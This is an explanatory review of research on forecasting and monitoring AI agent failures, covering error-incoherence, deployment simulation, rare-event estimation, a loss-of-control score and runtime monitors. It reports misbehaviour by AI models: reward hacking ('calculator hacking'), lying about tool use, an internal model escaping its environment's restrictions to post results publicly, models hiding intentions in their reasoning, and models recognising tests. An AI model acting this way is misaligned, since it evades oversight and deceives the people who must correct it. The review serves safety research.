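In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured error-incoherence in language models. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the openly available Qwen3 family, all of which can write out their reasoning before they answer. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), questions about safety-relevant attitudes such as a wish to survive, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that an agent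 solves by editing code.

The researchers collected at least 30 samples per question. For the multiple-choice tests they used ten different sets of worked examples, with three samples for each. For SWE-bench they ran every task 30 times and applied the formula above to each unit test, a small automatic check of the code. Multiple-choice answers needed a version for probabilities:

$$\text{error} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(y\,\|\,\bar f) + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar f\,\|\,f)\big].$$

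Here $y$ is the correct answer, $f$ is the model's set of probabilities in one sample, $\bar f$ is the normalised geometric mean of these over the samples, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term corresponds to squared bias and the second to variance.

The most robust finding is that every model's error-incoherence rose on questions where it reasoned longer or took more actions. On SWE-bench, the rise was steepest for o3-mini, which started lowest, and gentler for o4-mini, which started higher. The paper shows most of these effects as curves and gives few numbers.

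Long reasoning may simply be a sign of a hard question, so the researchers also split the samples for each question at the median length. The longer half was more incoherent even though accuracy was similar. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that a long chain of plausible reasoning may be able to justify more of the answer options than a short one, whichever model writes it. That is a fair objection to any claim about what causes the inconsistency, but a supervisor who only wants to know whether another attempt might turn out differently can use the correlation without knowing its cause.

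Model size had a less regular effect. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on MMLU at every level of difficulty. Their error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions, but on the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. Bias shrank at a similar rate on easy and hard questions, while variance shrank much more slowly on hard ones. The researchers also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, so the networks learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

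Raising the models' reasoning budgets lowered error-incoherence slightly, except in Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers lowered it much more. The researchers drew 320 answers to each GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the group size, and bias did not change. With the erratic robot's figures, averaging in groups of four would cut the variance from 0.16 to 0.04 and the error-incoherence from 0.8 to 0.5. Groups of 32 would cut them to 0.005 and 0.11. The carpet robot's error would stay at 0.2 at any group size.

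### Industrial accidents or wrong goals

Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. They argue that a language model is a dynamical system, whose state changes step by step, and that very few such systems optimise a fixed goal. A model has to be trained to do so, and random deviations accumulate from step to step unless something corrects them. They say that goals developers trained for by mistake would still produce consistent failures, so they recommend relatively more work on reward hacking.

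The best-known critique is *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, which a LessWrong member called RobertM posted in February 2026. RobertM responds to the argument from dynamical systems that systems that produce grammatical English are just as rare, yet training finds them. The post also argues that in most of the experiments, error-incoherence stayed level or fell as models grew. One of the researchers replied under the post that it clearly rose in two of three settings. Those two are the weakest, however, because one is the experiment with tiny networks and the other is a survey of opinions. The survey comes from a blog post by Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a co-author of the paper. Five people ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The results for real language models are mixed.

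RobertM's more damaging objection is that error-incoherence is a ratio, so a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost perfectly "incoherent" but hardly ever wrong. Under the robots' formula, an agent that fails every task at the same rate $q$ has an error-incoherence of $1-q$. If engineers cut the erratic robot's failures from 20% to 1%, its error-incoherence rises from 0.8 to 0.99, even though its owner can now predict the result of a visit far better. The researcher replied that mostly inconsistent errors are still preferable, because the model would not pursue the same unwanted goal across copies and over time. The team conceded that some of its writing had overstated the implications and the word "coherence" had caused confusion, and revised the blog post.

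The reply assumes that inconsistent failures have no common aim, but pass-or-fail scores can't establish this. Suppose a coding agent fails in one run out of five, each time by deleting the customer database in exactly the same way. It scores 0.8, like the erratic robot, because the measure is based only on whether each run passes or fails, not on how similar the failures are.

Measuring bias also requires a defined target. The open-ended safety questions had none, so Hägele and colleagues could measure only how much the answers varied. Even where a target exists, the measured error can be misleading if the target is flawed. For example, an agent that passes every unit test by reward hacking has no measured error to divide into bias and variance. The researchers believe their tasks had no meaningful flaw of this kind, so their results can't show how often flawed objectives lead to consistent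 failures.

RobertM also objects that the paper assumes there are no deceptive schemers, systems that hide an unwanted aim. The researcher answered that a schemer would reach the same unwanted outcome consistently and would therefore count as bias. That is true only if the tests include the situation in which the schemer acts, and even then the failure may barely change the average. Suppose one flat in 10,000 has acid in the sink, and the erratic robot always pours bleach there. Adding this lethal failure lowers its error-incoherence only from 0.8 to 0.7996. Rabanser and colleagues similarly exclude safety violations from their overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% can still have a high average.

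Inconsistent failures can also have causes that developers could remove. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another LessWrong post, suggests that an agent may lose track of a warning it read early in a long task, may never look for the information it needs, or may have everything it needs and still choose badly. Researchers could tell these causes apart by repeating the warning just before the decision, or by giving the agent a way to ask for more information. The post predicts that lost warnings will explain most of the measured inconsistency, but it reports no experiment.

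### Newer agents

The models in the Hot Mess study date from 2025. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, ran a newer model, Qwen3.6-27B, eight times on each of 150 SWE-bench tasks. It solved 77 tasks in all eight runs and 28 in none. The number of successes on each task gives an error-incoherence of about 0.15, or 0.17 after a correction for the small number of runs. Most of this agent's error was therefore consistent, even though its runs averaged 61 steps. The figure isn't directly comparable with those of Hägele and colleagues, who scored single unit tests and used models with reasoning switched on. Still, it is a counterexample to the idea that errors on long tasks are always mostly inconsistent.

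The same experiment shows that the ratio can be misleading. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, had mixed results on 71 tasks, compared with 45 for the larger model, so a supervisor would find the smaller model harder to predict. Yet its error-incoherence was slightly lower, between 0.11 and 0.14, because it failed about twice as often overall.

Other agents vary more. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), a set of scientific programming tasks, 28% of model-task pairs had both a success and a failure in three attempts. Gemini had mixed results on 33 of the 85 tasks, Kimi on 29 and Astra on 8. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models released up to mid-2026 five times per task and found low consistency in all of them. They measured consistency by averaging $(2p-1)^2$ over tasks, where $p$ is the success rate on a task. The carpet robot would score 1 and the erratic robot 0.36. The score doesn't rise merely because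 an agent makes fewer errors on tasks it used to fail every time. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which fits the Hot Mess hypothesis, though a weak model can also score high by failing every time.

### When an action cannot be undone

Averaging worked on GPQA because an answer to an exam question changes nothing until somebody uses it. Hägele and colleagues call averaging impractical for agents that act in the world, because people typically can't undo what the agent did.

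Repeating a harmful action makes matters worse. If the erratic robot fails by spilling acid on a marble floor, the probability of at least one spill in three visits is 49%. Software agents can also do harm by repeating an action when they can't tell whether it has taken effect. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested 16 models with faults in the software they were using. The agents mishandled the fault in about half of the runs, and 41.3% of those runs produced a duplicate effect, as when someone pays twice because they are unsure whether the first payment went through.

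Supervisors can instead resample before the agent acts. They might ask three copies of an agent to propose the next action and carry it out only if all three agree. If each proposal has an independent 20% chance of being a particular harmful action, all three will propose it only 0.8% of the time. This check causes delays, because all three copies will propose a good action only 51% of the time, and a person would have to decide most of the other cases. The check is useless against a consistent failure, because the copies will all propose the same wrong action, and their agreement may reassure the supervisor.

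The copies are also not independent if they share a history. In one run that Shen and colleagues examined, the agent turned to the wrong part of a program at its sixth step. When the researchers restarted it from just before that step, 9 of 32 attempts succeeded, but when they restarted it from just after, none of 32 did. The failure was a matter of chance at the start but had become consistent after that step, so polling copies at step 50 would have been too late.

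Restarting an agent discards the history that contains its mistakes. Shen and colleagues restarted 30 failing runs eight times each, at points where their measurements suggested that restarting was better than continuing. The new runs succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% if the original runs had continued. The agent worked in software containers that the researchers could reset, and in 35 of 47 failed runs its chance of success fell most sharply at or before its first edit to a file. Until that edit, starting again takes only computing time. Once an agent has sent a payment or released a gas, restarting it does not undo the harm.

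## Forecasting misbehaviour before release

When nobody can undo an agent's harmful actions, its developer needs to know before release how likely the agent is to take them. OpenAI has tested such forecasts on three of its models by giving each model the openings of real conversations with its predecessor. The typical forecast came within a factor of 1.5 of the real rate, but the latest set of forecasts did no better overall than assuming nothing would change. The events that matter most for control are also too rare for this method to measure, and the techniques that can estimate rarer events depend on assumptions that are hard to check before release.

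### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method, which OpenAI calls deployment simulation. It has five steps:

1. The researchers draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including that message and delete the rest.
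2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list, fix the grading instructions for each kind and count how often it occurs. They freeze these rates as the forecast.
5. After release, they apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare.

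If $X$ is the new model and $Y$ the current one, the forecast for a category $c$ of misbehaviour is

$$r_c(X \to Y) \approx r_c(X),$$

where the left side is the rate when $X$ answers messages that users sent to $Y$, and the right side is the rate when people use $X$. The method assumes that users will keep sending much the same messages. It also simulates only one reply, so it leaves out how users react and where the conversation goes next. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

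The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, stripped of identifying information. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample excludes business customers, conversations with attached files and the coding agent Codex. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded the replies for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as hate speech. Most of the others are forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished an unfinished task.

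Tests built from real conversations are also harder for a model to recognise. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, any forecast based on its behaviour in tests will be too optimistic. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, but correctly identified nearly all the material from conventional tests.

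### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, an older OpenAI test set made of prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. When a category's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the test set.

Those percentages represent 12 and 7 correct predictions out of 13. Three of the test set's six misses were ties on extremist content, where the test set had found no failures in any model and so predicted no change. Without those three comparisons, the simulation was right 9 times out of 10 and the test set 7 times out of 10. Nobody knows before release which categories will change by a factor of 1.5. Across all 27 comparisons, including the small changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the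 test set 16 times.

Predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, over 60 pairs of category and model. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that gets this ordering roughly right will correlate well. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published figures is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing the rates of its predecessor, GPT-5.2.

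The researchers' own test of that simple alternative gave the same result. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed count. The simulation did better than the previous model's rate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 whose rate changed less. The table gives some of the successes and failures, in cases per 100,000 replies.

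| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Three categories account for nearly all of the overall result. The simulation's loss on fabricated facts roughly cancelled its gain on lying about tools, so it came out behind overall mainly because of calculator hacking.

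Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts, shown in the table, on 20 April. This was after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The March forecasts did not significantly beat either the previous model's rates or the older test set. The April forecasts narrowly beat the test set (p = 0.047), after the team corrected an error in how it calculated the test set's estimates. The researchers do not count this result as confirmation because they found the error after seeing the outcomes.

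### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking is a form of reward hacking in which a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. It first appeared in GPT-5.1. For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. The forecast implied that the rate would fall to less than a sixth of its earlier level, but it tripled.

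Williams and colleagues looked for the cause of such errors by having GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations. The model and messages were the same as in actual use, so any difference in rates must have come from the simulated environment. This also let them measure the effect of using older messages separately, by comparing these replies with GPT-5.4's replies to messages sent to GPT-5.2.

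The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main fault was that they generated the replies with different software from the production system, and they have since fixed this. Engineers can repair software more easily than they can foresee what users will write. But the two kinds of error sometimes partly cancel, so repairing one can make a particular forecast worse. The repaired version needs the same test as the old one, with forecasts frozen before a release.

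Rates also drift while a model is in use. In the median category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although changes to the system prompt (OpenAI's standing instructions to the model) may explain some of this. The researchers conclude that samples should come from the most recent conversations.

Grading may also become harder. To detect misalignment, graders read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which works only while that reasoning reveals what the model is doing. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's output also referred much more often to being tested, and according to Transformer, a publication about AI, the outside evaluator Apollo Research concluded that this made its tests less useful.

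Outsiders can't repeat the study with OpenAI's private data, but they can do a rougher version. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They correctly picked the better of two models 64% of the time using the WildChat replay.

### Agents that use tools

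A chat reply depends mostly on the conversation, but an agent's next action also depends on files, websites and other programs that may have changed since the original run. It is often impossible to rebuild these exactly. Running an unreleased agent on the live systems instead could cause the damage that the forecast is meant to warn about.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools. When the agent issues a command, the simulator writes a plausible response. It can consult the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier commands and their results, and read-only versions of network services. It can also run some commands on the copied code. The original run is useful partly because it includes tool failures, such as a brief service outage, and unexpected tool failures often lead agents to misbehave.

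The team tried this on about 120,000 runs of Codex by OpenAI employees. To check how realistic the simulations were, they showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same run and asked which was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra help and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of the extra help, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

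A judge's failure to tell simulated runs from real ones is weaker evidence than a correct forecast, since the judge may overlook a detail that would change the agent's behaviour. GPT-5.4 misbehaved at similar rates in simulated and real runs, which is more direct evidence. The researchers then forecast that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories. They don't compare this forecast with GPT-5.5's later record, so the evidence for agents shows that the simulation can reproduce known rates, but not yet that it can predict new ones. The sample also included only runs for which the team had the complete code, which excludes much of what agents do elsewhere.

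### The arithmetic of rare events

Even a perfect simulation needs enough trials. Suppose an agent does something harmful with probability $p$ in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no harm in $N$ runs is $(1-p)^N$. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

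To show that a failure rate is below 1 in 10 million, a developer therefore needs about 30 million runs without a failure. If each run takes an hour, that is about 3,400 years of running time, although many runs can happen in parallel. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing it. OpenAI puts the practical limit of its method at about 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a service that handles a billion messages a day would produce 5,000 failures a day.

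The 30 million trials must also be independent and take place in the relevant conditions. If the carpet robot visits the same 1,000 flats 30,000 times each, it makes 30 million visits but tests only 1,000 floors. If it never failed, that would show only that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such flats cause it to fail. The erratic robot's visits would all count as independent trials, because its failures don't depend on the flat. Bellot and colleagues' theorem implies that trials in ordinary conditions, however many, give no bound for rare emergencies.

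### Reaching rarer events with fewer trials

Several methods get around the need for millions of trials by adding an assumption. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling, in which one samples from a model that misbehaves often and then corrects for the difference. They make an unsafe copy of the model by altering its internal activations, draw $k$ replies $x_i$ from the copy, and calculate

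$$\hat{P}(\text{harm}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

Here $p(x_i)$ is the probability that the original model gives the reply, $q(x_i)$ is the probability that the copy does, and $h(x_i)$ is 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if not. Suppose the original gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 times and the copy does so half the time. A sample of 500 replies will probably contain no harmful ones if it comes from the original, and about 250 if it comes from the copy. Those 250 have an average weight of 1/5,000, so the formula gives 1 in 10,000.

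The method needed between a tenth and a twentieth of the samples that plain repetition needs. It mainly assumes that the copy can produce every harmful reply that the original can. Mixing in a little of the original model guarantees this in theory, but most estimates will still be too low if the copy rarely produces the kind of harm typical of the original. The method also needs access to the model's internals and a reliable judge of harm. It is harder to apply to agents, because the weight is a product over every piece of text in the run, and such products can vary enormously over a long run.

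Each estimate applies to one wording of one request, and Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording could change the risk by several orders of magnitude. They also showed that testing a single reply can mislead. The openly available model Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they took only its most likely reply to each. When they drew 10,000 replies per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

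In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each test request produces the harmful behaviour, then extrapolate from the ten riskiest requests to larger numbers of requests. They assume that $-\log Q(n)$ follows a power law in $n$, where $Q(n)$ is the probability of harmful behaviour that only one request in $n$ exceeds. For example, if $Q(100)$ is $10^{-6}$ and $Q(1{,}000)$ is $10^{-4}$, the exponent has shrunk by a third, so it should shrink by a third again with each further tenfold increase in $n$. The predicted probability is then $10^{-2.67}$, or about 0.2%, for the riskiest request in 10,000 and about 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000.

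Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast how risky the worst of 90,000 would be, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. The researchers assume that test requests and real requests come from the same distribution, and that the ten riskiest test requests show the shape of the tail. A failure that needs a particular trigger, such as a code word that no test request resembles, would not show up in the trend.

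A third approach climbs to a rare event through less rare ones. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, start with random prompts, keep those that produce the most severe behaviour, search for similar prompts that are at least as bad, and repeat. The probability of the final event is the product of the steps:

$$P(F_m) = P(F_1)\,P(F_2\mid F_1)\cdots P(F_m\mid F_{m-1}).$$

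If each step keeps the worst tenth, six steps reach an event with a probability of one in a million. The method needs no access to the model's internals, and Eshra and colleagues got estimates from as few as 200 trials. But they measured excessively long and repetitive replies, which vary by degree, and there may be no intermediate steps when an agent either deletes the database or doesn't. Their prompts were also strings of words generated from random numbers, and they warn that their results don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) similarly needs fewer trials because it concentrates them on inputs where a model tends to fail, which works only if the failures follow a pattern that a small sample can reveal.

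### A score for loss of control

Huang and colleagues at Tsinghua University and other institutions try to predict which models are most prone to dangerous behaviour, without estimating how often it will occur in use. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), they argue that a system escapes human control only if three things coincide. It must have a motive that differs from what people want, the capability to act on it, and the ability to continue despite monitoring. Their loss-of-control score is the product

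$$\text{LoC} = M \times C \times E,$$

where each factor runs from 0 to 1. Motive ($M$) is the average of five aspects, including self-preservation and power-seeking. Capability ($C$) averages three and evasion of monitoring ($E$) five. A set of 29 tasks measures these 13 aspects. A model with 0.4 for motive, 0.7 for capability and 0.3 for evasion would score 0.084, and halving any one factor would halve the score. The models in the study scored between 0.06 and 0.17.

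To validate the score, Huang and colleagues built 400 test cases in isolated environments, with 20 variants of each of 20 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent runs short of memory on a shared computer and may shut down another program to free some. A case counts as a failure only if the agent takes the specified harmful action and a monitoring model doesn't flag it. Across 13 models, the correlation between the score and the average failure rate was 0.84. Across all combinations of model and scenario it was 0.57, so the score accounted for about a third of the variation in failure rates.

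With only 13 models, a 95% confidence interval for the higher figure runs from about 0.54 to 0.95. That interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the models as independent and five of them belong to the Qwen family.

The more serious problem is that the scores and the scenarios share components. Each scenario combines one aspect of motive, one of capability and one of evasion, and the researchers chose harmful actions that reflect those three aspects. For the comparison within scenarios, they calculated the score from the same three. This is like predicting driving test results from separate tests of parking, steering and signalling. The prediction is useful, but it is little help in anticipating accidents with other causes.

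The overlap probably makes the correlations look like stronger evidence about loss of control in general than they are, but they are still some evidence. The tasks are mostly questions and short exercises, while the scenarios are long runs with tools, so a model could have expressed a preference in the questions without acting on it in the runs. An intervention also provides some evidence. When the researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B against its three worst motives, using prompts separate from the test cases, its failure rate in the scenarios fell from 32% to 25%.

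A fairer test would use incidents from real use, or scenarios written by people who had not seen the list of aspects. It would also compare the product of the three factors with simpler predictors, such as their average or the evasion factor alone, because a high correlation doesn't show that the factors should be multiplied.

The failure rates also don't show how often agents would fail in ordinary use, because some scenarios push the agent towards the harm. In one, the agent's instructions tell it to keep a secret copy of malicious software that it is supposed to destroy. The result then depends partly on how readily a model obeys bad instructions. Developers may find the score useful for deciding which models to examine first, but they can't use it to estimate how many failures to expect per million runs.

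### Forecasting a strategy that nobody has seen

All the rates so far are for kinds of misbehaviour that somebody had already named. A new strategy has no category yet and no grader to detect it. To forecast it, researchers must get the agent to use it in a test and then recognise it as misbehaviour.

Deployment simulation has one success of this kind. Williams and colleagues audited a simulation of GPT-5.1 and found that the audit would have revealed calculator hacking before release. They did this retrospectively, and the case was easy because calculator hacking was GPT-5.1's most common misaligned behaviour. For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new types of misbehaviour. The researchers calculate that this excludes new types more common than about 1 in 35,000 replies, if the audit never misses a type with at least ten cases in the sample. A type just below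 that rate could still occur more than 28,000 times in a billion replies.

More trials don't help if the tests never give the agent a chance to use the strategy. Old conversations contain requests that people made to a less capable model, and Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't cover sudden expansions in what a model can do. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a case, an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods. Limited use by staff revealed kinds of failure that the tests before deployment had not captured. In one evaluation, the model was supposed to post its results only to an internal Slack channel, but it got past the restrictions on its environment and posted them on a public website. Earlier models had given up when they met such restrictions. Their good record was therefore evidence of limited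 persistence as much as of respect for the rules, and it did not carry over to a model that kept trying.

OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, retrained the model and added monitoring of whole runs before letting staff use it again. When it replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI could then test for these failures, as for any known category, but it had to see each one happen first. That is acceptable only if the first occurrence does no serious harm.

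## Predicting harmful actions while an agent is running

A forecast made during a run can catch failures that nobody saw in testing, because it can use what the agent has already done. It must predict a harmful step while there is still time to stop it. *DreamGuard* (2026) describes a monitor for language-model agents that makes this judgment before every step. The monitor receives the user's instructions, the history of the run and the agent's proposed action, and returns "pass", "hold" or "block". It should hold or block the hazardous step, and rarely do either in a run that would have ended safely.

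In Wiener's race between harm and correction, an early warning leaves more time for the correction. If an agent takes a step every five seconds, a warning four steps before the harm leaves 20 seconds. Software can pause the agent in that time, but a person would hardly have time to read what it has been doing. A monitor's usefulness therefore depends on how early it warns as well as on how many harms it catches.

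### Reading a plan or simulating the agent

*Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) is an early comparison of methods for forecasting what agents will do. It used Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes four boxes onto four marked squares. The worker can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. The researchers trained four kinds of agents to play. Two of them, MuZero and Thinker, try out sequences of moves in a learned world model before they act. DRC has no such model but behaves as if it plans, for instance by playing better when it has more time to compute. IMPALA does not plan. A separate network then predicted each agent's next five actions on new levels, and a forecast counted as correct only if all five were right.

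The predictor was right about MuZero 40% of the time when it received only the current position and action, and 87% of the time when it also received the sequence of moves that MuZero had explored most. Thinker's plans helped about as much. For DRC and IMPALA, the researchers gave the predictor the agents' activations, which are the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its output. These helped only moderately.

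Getting all five actions right 87% of the time is like getting each one right about 97% of the time. At that rate, a forecast of 50 actions would be entirely right about a quarter of the time. The agents also always took their most probable action, so the test didn't include the randomness of most language-model agents.

Chung and colleagues also tested forecasts of a single event. They painted one empty square blue and asked whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. Plans helped with this forecast too, but the activations of DRC and IMPALA did not. The likely reason is that the blue square did not affect the reward, so those networks may have ignored it. Similarly, if designers forget to include some harm in the reward, the agent's activations may contain little information about it. The planning agents' world models did include the blue square, but only because the researchers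 had trained them to predict the whole picture.

For DRC and IMPALA, the researchers also simulated each agent's policy for five steps in a learned world model and gave the result to the predictor. With an accurate model, this worked even better than reading the plans of MuZero and Thinker. The researchers then made the world model worse in three separate tests, by shrinking it, by randomly cancelling 25% of the agent's actions, and by showing the worker up to one square away from its true position. Forecasts of actions generally suffered more when they relied on simulation than on plans. In the shrunken model, for example, the worker could push a box through a wall. After such an error, the simulated agent may face a position it never met in training and behave unlike the real one. A plan based on a poor model can still show what the agent is about to try. For the blue square, neither method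 was consistently better, probably because the poor models often got the event itself wrong.

### Written reasoning as a source of warning

Most language-model agents write out some reasoning before they act, often including a plan. Unlike MuZero's search, which determines the next move by design, this reasoning may omit factors that affect the action or include considerations that don't.

The reasoning is still informative. In March 2025, OpenAI reported that its models' reasoning often included open statements of an intention to cheat, such as "Let's hack", and that a second model could flag these passages. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) then tested monitors in 24 environments and found that, in almost every setting, those that read the reasoning did much better than those given only actions and final outputs. Models that reasoned for longer were generally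 easier to monitor.

Someone who reads only a model's final answer can miss a lot about what influenced it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined openly available models that had received misleading hints. In 55.4% of the cases where the reasoning mentioned a hint's influence, the answer did not. In 11.8% of cases, neither the reasoning nor the answer mentioned it. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap in models that repeat part of their internal computation. In several examples, more repetition shortened the final answer and removed the explanation of how the model had used a cue, although the reasoning still contained that explanation.

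Those results are mostly about explaining what a model has done. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) tested whether it is possible to predict if open models will comply with harmful requests or refuse them. Further training had weakened the models' safety training. Their written reasoning could be misleading. One model wrote that a request was illegal and that it should not answer, and then answered it.

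A linear probe did better than any method based on the text. The probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. With 100 training examples, it beat both GPT-4.1 and a group of seven graduate students. The students who studied the same examples did worse than those who didn't, apparently because they picked up irrelevant cues such as the length of the reasoning. In one larger test, the probe scored 69 out of 100 and the best text-based method scored 52. After 20 sentences of reasoning, the probe could predict the model's answer up to 50 sentences before it appeared. This early warning is useful, but the cases were easy because each request was openly harmful and the probe only had to predict whether the model would comply.

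Written reasoning may also become less informative. OpenAI found that directly training a model to produce acceptable reasoning can teach it to hide its intentions while it continues to misbehave. Ordinary reinforcement learning did not clearly have this effect, but OpenAI examined only two large training runs. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) adds that existing tests do not separate a model's tendency to write out its reasoning from its need to do so. The difference matters because a model that needs written steps to complete a hard task has to reveal some of its plan in them, while a mere habit of writing may be missing from the next model. Openly harmful intentions in the reasoning therefore justify a warning, but their absence is weak evidence that a run is safe.

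### Harm that builds up from innocent-looking steps

Actions are harder to interpret when each is defensible by itself. A university administrator might publish admission criteria, revise their weights and discuss which applicants suit which professors. These are normal parts of the job, but together they could help the administrator admit candidates chosen in advance. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether a monitor can recognise such patterns. It contains 1,000 trajectories from academia, law, cybersecurity, politics and daily life, each with five to ten steps. GPT-5-mini wrote an honest version of each task and a version with a hidden unethical aim. The researchers cut the unethical versions just before the first openly unethical act, then asked people and models whether each trajectory was honest or unethical.

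The benchmark uses the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of warnings that are right) with recall (the share of harmful cases that receive a warning):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

Half of the trajectories are unethical, so a monitor that labels every trajectory unethical has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.667.

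| Who or what made the prediction | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| People | 0.907 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.852 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.839 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.815 |
| Linear probe of Llama 3.3 70B's activations | 0.774 |
| *Always answering "unethical"* | *0.667* |
| GPT-4o | 0.613 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.455 |
| Qwen3Guard models (three sizes) | 0.175 to 0.261 |

The figure for people is probably too high, because the researchers removed annotators who scored below 0.3. It is also based on 40 trajectories in each area, and the annotators agreed only moderately. GPT-5-mini had an advantage because it wrote the trajectories.

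Developers train guardrail models such as Qwen3Guard to recognise harmful content. The three Qwen3Guard models did badly here because the content was not yet harmful. When the researchers included the unethical act, the largest model recognised most of the harm, scoring between 0.70 and 1.00 depending on the area.

Most monitors also needed nearly all of the steps before the unethical act. Given only the first 40%, the probe scored between 0.00 and 0.11, so it gave almost no correct warnings, and Gemma3-27B scored between 0.17 and 0.34. GPT-5-mini still did well. GPT-4o did better in every area with 40% of the steps than with all of them, which is odd if evidence of a hidden aim builds up over time. The early steps may contain an accidental clue that models related to GPT-5-mini can detect, even though the researchers tried to remove telltale wording.

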